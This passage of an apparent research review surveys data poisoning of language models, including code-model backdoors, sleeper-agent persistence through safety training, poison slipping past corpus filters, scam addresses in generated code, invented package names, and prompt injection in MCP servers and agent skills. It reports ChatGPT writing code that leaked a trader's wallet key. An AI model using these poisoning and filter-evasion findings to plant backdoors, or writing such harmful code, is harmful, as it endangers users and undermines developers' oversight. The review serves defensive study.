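Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer. Souly and colleagues skipped this step by placing the poison in the training set themselves.

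### Twenty samples of code

Experiments on code models have mostly used poisoning rates above 1%. In CodeSearchNet, a widely used dataset with about 500,000 Java functions, a 1% rate would mean altering about 5,000 of them. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning 20 functions.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned three small code models for code summarisation, in which a model reads a function and writes a short description of it. Some functions in the training data contained a trigger and were paired with a fixed, false description. An attack succeeded if the model gave that description for a new function containing the trigger. The false description does no damage by itself, but a reviewer who trusts it might accept malicious code.

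Wang and colleagues report that 20 poisoned samples among 454,451, or 0.004%, implanted a backdoor. This is true, but the backdoor was weak. Their success rates of over 80% come from smaller training sets:

| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 samples | CodeT5, 454,451 samples | CodeT5+, 300,000 samples | CodeT5+, 454,451 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 82.9% | 2.2% | 61.1% | 2.9% |
| Varied by simple rules | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.2% |
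| Written by a model for each function | under 2% | 0% | 49% | 0.02% |

The third model, PLBART, never gave the planted description with 20 samples in a training set of 100,000 or more.

Clean data dilutes the poison, but far less than a fixed poisoning rate would imply. Adding 50% more clean data made the same 20 samples nearly useless, which seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, but 20 is probably close to the minimum for a dataset of this size. In a training set of 10,000 functions, nine poisoned samples were enough for success rates above 80% in almost every test, so a training set 30 times as large needed only roughly twice as many.

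Individual results also vary a lot. With the rule-based trigger, the attack's success rate against CodeT5 was 10% with a training set of 250,000 examples and 52% with one of 300,000, though the larger set should have been harder to poison.

Wang and colleagues' models were trained on the 20 poisoned samples ten times each, for 200 exposures in total. Souly and colleagues' models were trained on each of the 250 poisoned documents once. The two experiments therefore differed much less in exposure to poison than in the number of poisoned samples.

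Half of the repositories in the Java dataset contribute at least 20 functions, so an attacker who hijacked one of them could supply all 20 poisoned functions. Near-deduplication would probably not help much, since the poisoned functions would share only the trigger.

### Batch size and rare triggers

Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 1 in most of their tests, which favors the attacker because each poisoned sample then produces a model update based on that sample alone. In a batch of 32, a poisoned sample is usually averaged with 31 clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 reduced the attack's average success rate from more than 80% to less than 5%.

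Part of this drop may come from weaker training overall, since a model with a batch size of 32 makes one thirty-second as many updates in each pass through the data as one with a batch size of 1. PLBART's normal descriptions fell from 18.3 to 2.7 on a standard quality measure. The other two models still wrote fairly good descriptions, though, so weaker training can't explain the whole drop. Larger batches may also offer little protection in pretraining, where developers use them routinely and the 250 poisoned documents still worked.

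Rare triggers worked somewhat better than common ones. Wang and colleagues compared 96 words that each appeared in 0.1% to 1% of the functions. Rarer words tended to succeed more often in all three models, but the correlation was small in two and moderate in the third. Words that never appeared in the clean data worked best and almost never set off the backdoor by accident. This makes sense because the clean data doesn't teach the model any other use for such words. People building a corpus could look for rare words, but a large corpus contains a huge number that nobody planted.

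Wang and colleagues tested a standard method for finding poisoned samples, which ranks samples by how unusual they look in a model's internal representation and removes the highest-ranked ones. It missed every poisoned sample in both datasets they tried, one with 8 among 10,000 and the other with 20 among 300,000. The test was strict because they removed only one and a half times as many samples as they had poisoned, 12 and 30 respectively. A builder willing to discard thousands of samples might have caught some.

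### Insecure code

Attacks on code completion predate the current generation of models. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues got code models to recommend an insecure form of encryption. In 2024, Aghakhani and colleagues hid vulnerable code in documentation comments, and Yan and colleagues used a language model to disguise it from tools that check code for security flaws. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes this last attack, CodeBreaker, as the strongest of those it covers, but in that paper's tests, 1% to 5% of the training data was poisoned. These studies are good evidence that poisoned data can get past code scanners, but much weaker evidence of how few samples an attacker needs.

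In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) achieved some of the highest success rates for making a model write insecure code. Their trigger is a formatting style that many developers' tools apply automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to change the victim's prompt. They tested the attack on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and planted one type of vulnerability at a time.

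The poisoned model wrote code that failed to check user input properly in 95% of test cases with the trigger and 3% without it. With the trigger, the rate was 91% on real scripts for similar tasks and 47% on randomly chosen real scripts. SQL injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a database, was harder to plant. With the trigger, its rates were 67% on the test cases, 35% on real scripts for similar tasks and 1% on randomly chosen ones.

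The attack also made the model worse at ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a standard test, the original model solved 85.4% of problems on its first attempt, and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. A careful user might notice the larger drops but could easily blame them on normal fine-tuning.

This attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result for others to download, which Fendley and colleagues would class as model poisoning. The attacker is in a much stronger position than someone who plants files on GitHub, because they choose the training data, its order and how long training lasts. This is closer to publishing a malicious package in a registry than to poisoning a corpus.

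That control turned out to be necessary. Tran and colleagues first taught the model to recognise formatting styles, using more than 100,000 real scripts from The Stack, and then trained it on 13,638 to 32,706 examples for each vulnerability, about half of them poisoned. When they mixed all the data into a single round of training, the attack failed and the models behaved like the originals. At these sizes, poison would make up about 6% to 12% of the mixture, far more than an attacker could hope for in a web corpus.

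Tran and colleagues blame the imbalance between poisoned and ordinary samples. The choice of trigger may have made the problem worse. About a fifth of the real scripts, or 20,000, used the trigger style but continued with ordinary code, so the clean data directly contradicted the poison. A code corpus would contain many more such counterexamples for any common formatting style. An attacker would probably need a more unusual trigger, which would then have to appear in the victim's prompt.

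### What later training does to a backdoor

Before releasing a model, developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and then preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Many add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. If the data for all these stages is clean, this training might remove a backdoor learned from web data during pretraining.

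Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four planted behaviours survived: writing gibberish after a trigger, revealing the prompt's contents after a trigger, and favouring certain products or false facts without a trigger.

The fourth, answering harmful requests, did not measurably survive safety training, although the trigger still changed the models' responses and often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were not capable enough to learn such a complicated behaviour, in which case a more capable model might have kept it.

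The gibberish backdoor clearly survived later training even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained less than half as many tokens, and they did not put those models through normal later training. So we know that 250 documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining, but not whether it would still work in a finished product.

When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data alone, the backdoor that switched the model to German slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data, though three tests were too few to show a clear pattern. A poisoned file may therefore matter less if it appears early in a long training run.

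Hu, Hu and colleagues published the most worrying result on persistence so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. All the later training, including reinforcement learning, was clean. The planted behaviour was to run a command that would let an attacker control the user's machine.

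With 0.1% poison, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the harmful command for 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string. Later training hardly affected the backdoor with the natural trigger, whose success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. Without the trigger, the model almost never produced the command.

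These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but the chance of success in a single attempt is lower. A behaviour that occurs in 8% of attempts would appear at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also used a large amount of poison. At their document lengths, 0.1% of the training data is about 500,000 documents. When they reduced this to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the command appeared for only 1.4% of the prompts, again with 32 attempts each. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Roughly the same amount of text that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment therefore produced a harmful backdoor that barely worked in Hu and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues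 did not report results for the more effective trigger with 2,500 documents, and it might have worked better.

Backdoors that an attacker trains directly into a finished model seem to survive further training. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 secure scripts. When given the trigger, the model wrote vulnerable code in 72% to 98% of cases before the fine-tuning, depending on the type of vulnerability, and in 60% to 98% afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues had already found in 2024 that "sleeper agent" backdoors survived safety training. Both teams inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so neither result is much evidence about poison from a web crawl.

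### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

Hu and colleagues' attack with the ordinary-text trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. If this trend held for larger models, today's leading models would be very vulnerable.

By contrast, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that clean supervised fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from the largest model than from the smallest. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data poisoned to make them prefer one company to a competitor, such as Boeing to Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference for the attacker's choice rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After fine-tuning, the smallest kept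 7.4 points of this increase and the largest kept 2.6.

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the larger models lost more of the poisoning's effect even though they were trained on more poisoned data. Each model got training data in proportion to its size, so at the same poisoning rate the largest was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data.

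One possible explanation is that Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, which may remove a slight preference that affects ordinary answers. But it does little to change how the model behaves after a trigger that never appears in the clean data. The two teams also used models of different sizes, with ranges that overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. It would be unwise for now to extend either trend to models a hundred times larger.

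### Getting past a real filter

Nearly all of these researchers placed the poison in the training data themselves. Graf and colleagues also tested whether poison could get past a real filtering process and into the data.

| Study | How the poison got in | Filter | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Placed directly | None | Gibberish or German text: low stakes |
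| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Placed directly | None | Answering dangerous requests: harmful |
| Wang and colleagues | Placed directly | None | False description of code: harmful if a reviewer trusts it |
| Tran and colleagues | Attacker trained the model | None | Vulnerable code: harmful |
| Zhang and colleagues | Placed directly | None | From gibberish to leaked prompts: partly harmful |
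| Hu and colleagues | Placed directly | None | Running an attacker's command: harmful |
| Graf and colleagues, training | Placed directly | None | Preference for a company: misleading |
| Graf and colleagues, filter test | Simulated web comments | Filters of a real corpus | None, as they trained no model on the result |

None of the models that learned a harmful behaviour got their poison through a real filter.

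For the filter test, Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found them on 3.4% of the pages. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments in stored copies of the pages with poisoned ones. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of these comments. The filters used for Dolma 3, a public training corpus, then let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

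0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who went only to pages with one would need about 6,300 comments, if every page accepted the post. The attackers who opened unwanted pull requests on GitHub in November 2026 reached nearly ten times that many repositories.

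But Graf and colleagues' comments were much shorter than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, averaging 37.5 words compared with 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments on otherwise normal pages would plant a backdoor, so the number needed could be much higher.

The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but not by detecting the poison. Pages with their original comments passed at only a slightly higher rate, 7.2%. The filters assess whether a whole page is worth keeping, so a harmful comment on a well-written page has a good chance of getting through.

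A poisoned code file is probably more likely than a comment to survive filtering. Its author controls the entire file and can write it to pass the quality rules, and version 3 of The Stack kept files from most of the repositories it crawled. But code filters differ from web filters, and no one has published a test like Graf and colleagues' for code.

Some corpus builders, including Tu and colleagues, also have a language model rewrite part of their data. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims about companies survived. Rewriting is meant to preserve what a text says, so poison that reads like ordinary information is likely to survive. This also matters for Hu and colleagues' attack, in which poison written as ordinary prose worked much better than poison that imitated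 conversations.

A filter could miss poisoned data even if its designers knew exactly which behaviour to look for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data. They used optimisation to construct other texts that pushed the model towards the response, and these texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The secret was harmless and was meant to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. An attacker could try the same method with a harmful response, which would not appear in the data for a filter to find.

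## Tests of deployed models for malicious content from the web

If malicious web content gets past a commercial lab's filters, the lab's models may repeat some of it. Researchers have therefore looked for scam addresses and nonexistent packages in the code that released models write. Finding either doesn't prove that the training data was poisoned, because a model can also copy an address from a search result or make up a package name.

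### The wallet case

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on Solana, a blockchain. The first versions were harmless. When the trader asked for a script that bought from the trading platform Pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key of the trader's wallet to a service called SolanaApis. Anyone with this key controls everything in the wallet. The trader lost about $2,500 within half an hour of running the script.

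*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines why ChatGPT suggested this service. Pump.fun had no official way to trade through a program, and the scammers' documentation used almost the same words as the trader's request. A legitimate service would have let the trader sign each transaction on their own computer and never asked for the key.

The scammers had spread their documentation over GitHub, Medium, Stack Exchange and Postman, a site for sharing programming interfaces. According to *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security company Netcraft, they also wrote tutorials and created dozens of GitHub repositories, using accounts with profile pictures, detailed biographies and a believable coding history. Netcraft thinks they designed these accounts to get into AI training data, though the accounts would also help fool human developers.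 GitHub quickly removed a repository that the victim reported, according to heise's news report *ChatGPT*. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found the scam still running under a slightly different domain.

ChatGPT probably found the address through a web search, although some security experts called this a case of AI poisoning. A screenshot of the conversation shows a list of sources, according to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*. The scammers had also registered the domain only two months earlier. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, couldn't have learned the address in training because its training data ended in October 2023.

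Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* similarly confuses training with search. It quotes a writer who published a web page about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists and ranked himself first. Leading chatbots repeated this within 24 hours, which is much too fast for training, so they must have found the page by searching.

A chatbot that relies on search will usually stop recommending a scam some time after the scam's pages disappear, but a model that learned the scam's address in training may keep recommending it.

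### How Scam2Prompt tests models

Chen and colleagues tested whether models also write code with scam addresses when they can't search the web. They started with 187,555 addresses of reported scam sites from the wallet maker MetaMask and 119,828 from the security company PhishFort. Most of the sites were offline or had no readable static page, which left 28,570.

A language model then read the visible text of each page and wrote programming requests based on it. Its instructions were to use several keywords from the page and to write requests likely to lead another model to that page. Three models wrote 265,114 requests in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and DeepSeek-V3 answered them.

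The result was more than a million programs. Chen and colleagues extracted the web addresses from them and checked the addresses with three services, ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. They counted a program as malicious if any service flagged any of its addresses. This rule catches more scams than requiring agreement would, but it raises more false alarms, for instance about a legitimate site that attackers had briefly taken over. The check isn't fully independent of the starting lists, because ChainPatrol's results include MetaMask's list.

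On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which answered them. These rates don't measure the risk from an ordinary programming question, because all the requests came from scam pages.

### The rates for later models

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark for newer models from the 3,150 requests, 1.2% of the total, for which all four models had written malicious code. Of these requests, 1,991 already named a known scam address and 1,159 did not. They took all 1,159 and a random 400 of the others. Three of the researchers read them and removed 182 that didn't call for a program, such as requests for a summary or for help with opening an account, which left 1,377.

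They gave these requests to seven models released in 2025:

| Model | Malicious code, all 1,377 requests | Blocked by a content filter | Malicious code, 637 requests that all seven models completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
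| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 49.1% |

The rates are about three to eleven times as high as the earlier 4.24%, but the benchmark includes only requests that had already made four models write malicious code. Chen and colleagues call it a stress test for this reason. They didn't run the seven models on the full set of 265,114 requests, so the results don't show whether newer models are worse.

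The test included only requests for which GPT-4o had already written malicious code, 1,377 in all. When Chen and colleagues tried them again in November 2025, GPT-4o wrote malicious code for only 50%. They suggest that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. But if a model's answers vary between runs, selection alone will lower the rate on the second attempt, because some of the requests will have produced malicious code the first time by chance.

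### Learned, copied or guessed

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. This is plausible because crawlers collect scam pages along with everything else, but some of the addresses have simpler explanations.

A model can copy a scam address from the request. The 1,991 requests that named a scam address and led all four models to write malicious programs account for 7,964 of those programs, about 18% of the total. The share from all requests that named a scam address is probably higher, because some of the requests that triggered fewer models must have named one too.

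A model can also guess an address. One request in the benchmark asked for a script that uses the API of a Bitcoin-mixing service and gave the service's name as a domain, "YoMix.IO". All four original models produced addresses on that domain, some by putting "api" in front of it and others by adding a version number at the end. Both are common conventions for API addresses, and a programmer who had never heard of the service might have guessed the same. Grok's code included a comment that the address was an assumption and that the user should verify it.

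Chen and colleagues found 2,029 malicious domains that all four models produced, and they take this overlap as a sign that different companies trained on the same scam pages. However, the models were answering the same requests, and a request that names a service makes them all more likely to guess the same domain. The models had fewer complete addresses in common, only 1,119. If they were mostly reproducing addresses from scam documentation, we would expect the complete addresses to match more often.

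Attackers can also register a domain after a model has invented it. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research team, asked two models for web addresses connected with 913 brands and monitored the invented domains that looked most dangerous. It flagged some of these domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them. The models couldn't have learned these scams from training data, because the scams didn't exist yet.

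A model's knowledge cutoff can rule out that it learned a scam domain from its training data, but cannot prove that it did. If a scammer first registered the domain after the cutoff, the model must have guessed it or copied it from the request. An older domain could have been in the training data, but the model could still have guessed it. The model may also have learned the domain from data collected while a legitimate company owned it, before it expired and a scammer bought it.

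Chen and colleagues list cutoffs between October 2023 and August 2024 for the four original models, although DeepSeek's is unofficial. They do not report when the scammers registered the domains. They infer from the cutoffs that scam sites missing from their starting lists had probably been active for over a year, but this assumes that the models had learned the addresses, which is the point in question.

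A test of three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 gives some support to the idea that models learn scam addresses. When requests named a scam address, the models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters both wrote malicious code 45.6% of the time. For other requests, the rate was 31.3% for the smaller model and 39.7% for the larger one. We would expect this pattern if the larger model had memorized more scam addresses. The smaller model also wrote fewer programs that contained any address, but that explains only about a third of the difference.

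Models have therefore probably learned some scam addresses from the web, but nobody knows how many of the malicious programs this explains. The scammers may not have meant to poison the models, since most scammers advertise to people and search engines.

Users could check the addresses in generated code against current blocklists, which would help wherever the addresses came from. General safety filters are a poor substitute. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4% of the malicious programs, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check its addresses reduced the rate of malicious programs from 50% to 29%. But search probably caused the trader's loss, so it seems to help only when the model uses it to look for warnings.

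### Packages that models invent

Models also recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these made-up names and wait for developers to install it. This method, known as slopsquatting, requires no access to training data. It resembles typosquatting, except that the model makes the mistake instead of the developer.

This is also easier to study than scam addresses, because registries record when someone published a package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on about 40,000 Python and JavaScript tasks in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist at the time. The tasks came from a study of 2024 models by Spracklen and colleagues, in which commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The best open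 models have since caught up with the best commercial models, which have barely improved.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, but this overlap may not be a sign of planted data. More than half of the names are one character away from a real package. Churilov suggests that the others may come from tutorials that use a package's informal name, or from naming conventions that the models apply too widely.

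Attackers have made little use of invented package names so far. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov accidentally published the list of 104 shared names on April 30, and it stayed public until November. People registered only one of them in that time, about the same share as among the names that had never been public. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of publication.

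The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had removed as malware. They may have learned some of these names from pages about the malicious packages. But typosquatters choose names that sound plausible, and models invent names in much the same way, so the models could have arrived at these names independently. npm has put harmless placeholders under the 13 names on its registry so that nobody else can use them, but no one can reserve every web address that a model might invent.

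Churilov's rates may be too low in one respect, because Churilov counted a name as correct if any package of that name existed. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a test of small models that run on a user's own computer, found that half of the names the models invented already belonged to low-quality squats or lookalikes on PyPI. A tool that only checks whether a package exists would approve all of these.

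Models are much more likely to invent names for projects that appeared too late to be in their training data. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) asked six models for the addresses of GitHub repositories, which consist of an owner's name and a repository name. The models got 0.9% of addresses wrong for repositories from before 2019 and 92.4% wrong for ten repositories from 2025. In 27% of attempts for the 2025 repositories, they gave an address that an attacker could have claimed. A cooldown before new projects are added to a corpus therefore has a drawback, because a model that doesn't know a project's real address may make one up.

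Churilov tested models from as late as March 2026, but the newest models Chen and colleagues tested are from 2025. There seems to be no published test for scam addresses in code written by the leading models from late 2026.

### Poison Fountain

Some people openly try to corrupt training data. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that offers website owners a practically endless supply of faulty data to feed to AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed that it works roughly as advertised. Website owners set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, which generates new text or code each time.

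Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, 98% of them unique. They checked a sample of 322 by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. The most common error was broken logic. One program, for example, recorded an empty value exactly when there was something to save. Other responses misused real APIs or stated false facts.

They then ran the code through the filters that BigCode used for StarCoder2, a family of models trained on The Stack v2. Poison Fountain's code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary files from GitHub. The filters mostly check a file's format, and Poison Fountain's code is well formatted. Text filters have a similar weakness. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the pass rate of text from another anti-crawler tool from 16.4% to 91.9%.

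That tool was a "tarpit", which wastes crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes is in FineWeb, a public corpus for training language models. So material aimed at AI crawlers has passed through a real corpus builder's entire process at least once, though the page contained only meaningless text.

Poison Fountain has had little measurable reach. Common Crawl, from which FineWeb is built, stored 14 documents from the project's own address between January and June 2026. It stored none from the only independent website that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could find using the service. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more.

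Code corpora copied from GitHub would not include these web pages, but a related tool called Slopinator puts poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, where a crawler collecting training code could find it.

The 14 documents are far fewer than Souly and colleagues' 250, and Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next instead of repeating one response to one trigger. Such varied errors, if they have any effect, seem more likely to make a model slightly less reliable than to give an attacker control over it.

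Removing this material would be difficult even though its purpose is public. PyPI can take down a malicious package for all its users, but no administrator can remove faulty code from all the independent websites that serve it. Blocking Poison Fountain's own address wouldn't be enough, because participating websites serve the code from their own addresses.

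## Tool registries and training data for tool use

Models learn to use tools partly by imitating recorded sessions of another model using them. To make these sessions, developers take tool descriptions from public directories, have a model write tasks for the tools, and have a "teacher" model attempt the tasks. Some developers run the real tools, while others have a model make up the tools' output.

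Outsiders write the tool descriptions and, if the tools are real, also control the tools' answers. Either can contain a prompt injection, which is text meant to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. An injection that an agent reads while working for a user can do immediate harm, but it doesn't change the model. It becomes data poisoning only if somebody records the session and trains a model on it.

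### Recording 1.5 million sessions

Xu and colleagues collected the servers for their dataset, Toucan, in June 2025 and kept 495, all of which ran on remote machines. They tested only whether the tools worked, so a malicious server that worked reliably would have passed.

Five models read the servers' descriptions and wrote tasks for their tools. They used popular servers more often. Xu and colleagues also picked 25 servers by hand for more open-ended tasks. Another model rated the tasks for qualities such as difficulty and realism. Three models then carried out the tasks on the live servers.

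Xu and colleagues discarded sessions that made no tool calls, received errors or contained local file paths. A model rated the rest for completeness and conciseness, and a separate filter searched for personal data in the server descriptions. None of these filters checks for prompt injections. A low conciseness rating might expose an unnecessary tool call, but a server could also put false information in its response to a call that the task required.

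Using remote servers protected the builders' computers, because the tools' code ran elsewhere, but it also let the servers' operators change the answers at any time. The dataset still contains the answers sent in June 2025, but inspecting a server today reveals little about what it sent then.

### Packages in practice environments

Developers often train coding agents on real software projects. They put a project and its dependencies into an isolated environment, where the agent edits the code and runs the tests. Building the environment usually requires installing packages from PyPI or npm, and the agent may install more while it works.

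A malicious package can run in a practice environment just as it would on a developer's computer, so the history of registry malware applies directly. Most registry malware would try to steal credentials, which would harm the developers without affecting what the model learns. A package written for poisoning could add text to the test results that the agent reads. Developers also tend to build an environment once and reuse it, so an environment built during the two and a half hours of the litellm attack could keep the malicious version long after PyPI removed it.

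There seems to be no published experiment in which a malicious package poisons a training environment, and no count of how many environments have contained such a package.

### Malware in tool directories

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 server listings from five directories in mid-2025. Four of the directories mainly link to servers kept elsewhere, and 99% of the servers they list are in public GitHub repositories. Anyone who takes over one of these repositories, as the PolinRider attackers did with thousands of others, may be able to change a listed tool without altering the directory.

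There is no good estimate of how many MCP servers are malicious. The security company TrendAI identified 4,982 security issues in 2,259 servers, but most were accidental flaws. It classed only 185 of the issues, all prompt injections, as malicious. One server can have several issues, so the number of malicious servers it found may be lower than 185.

Scanning MCP servers is slow or unreliable. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers built for the test. One caught four. The other, which uses a language model, caught more but needed about ten minutes and $0.50 per server. That would still be affordable for a dataset like Toucan, whose 495 servers would cost about $250 to scan.

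### Malware among agent skills

Researchers have studied agent skills much more thoroughly. A skill is a folder that contains instructions for an agent, usually in a file called SKILL.md, and sometimes includes scripts for the agent to run. The largest public registry is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026.

Within a single week in early February, counts of malicious skills on ClawHub, a small registry, ranged from 76 to more than a thousand. Koi (2026), a security company, found 341 among 2,857 skills around the beginning of the month, and 824 among more than 10,700 two weeks later. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 among the 3,984 skills that ClawHub had ever hosted by February 3, but they did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged.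 *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites another team's count of at least 1,184 by February 5.

Larger studies found much lower shares. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined two directories that index skills on GitHub. They ran the suspicious skills in isolation and counted only those whose behaviour confirmed the suspicion. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) covered ClawHub, and both checked their scanners' findings by hand. The figures in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) are ClawHub's own automated verdicts.

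| Counted by | Source and date | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two GitHub indexes, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, early February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub, February 16 | over 10,700 | 824 | under 7.7% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, published in March | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
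| *From Instructions to Exploits* | ClawHub, April 20 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May 31 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |

A few accounts have a large effect on these shares. Two publishers uploaded 552 of the 627 malicious skills found in the April snapshot, and without their uploads the share would be 0.11%. A single attacker was responsible for 54% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Similarly, one automated campaign dominated npm's count for 2025.

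Unlike registry malware, malicious skills mostly keep the harmful part outside executable code. Liu and colleagues found 84% of the malicious patterns in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes a campaign of 40 skills with instructions to first install a program called OpenClawCLI from a fake website. The skills passed the VirusTotal scan because they contained no malicious code themselves.

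Such a skill would poison training data more effectively than most malicious packages, because it connects an ordinary request, such as one for a Telegram tool, with a harmful instruction in plain language. The campaign also repeated the same instruction for many different requests. A model trained on enough of these files might learn that OpenClaw skills need the fake program. The attackers were targeting users, though, and the website was offline by February 9.

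The Stack v3 can contain few, if any, agent skills, because its crawl finished in August 2025 and skills first appeared in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that October. Future crawls of GitHub will collect many of them.

### How long malicious skills stayed up

None of these studies gives a typical exposure time for malicious skills, so the evidence comes from individual cases. On February 2, Snyk discovered a malicious skill that posed as ClawHub's official command-line tool. It was gone the next day, but according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, a renamed copy was still available and had nearly 100 installations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found eight malicious skills still online on February 5. Three of them had been there for at least a week, based on OpenSourceMalware's record of their publication dates.

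The longest documented delay involves a skill called omnicogg. A security company disclosed it in March 2026, but Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. By comparison, PyPI's slowest response to a malware report in 2025 took four days. The attacker had added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters to omnicogg, and many scanners skip files that large.

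The publisher hightower6eu may be an even worse case. VirusTotal (2026) named this account on February 2, after analysing 314 of its skills and finding all of them malicious. The ClawHub snapshot from April 20, 77 days later, contains 354 malicious skills from the account. However, Unit 42 reports that ClawHub removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious, so people may not have been able to install them in April. By July 15, all of hightower6eu's malicious skills had disappeared from the public registry, and only 23 of the snapshot's 627 malicious skills were still identifiable there.

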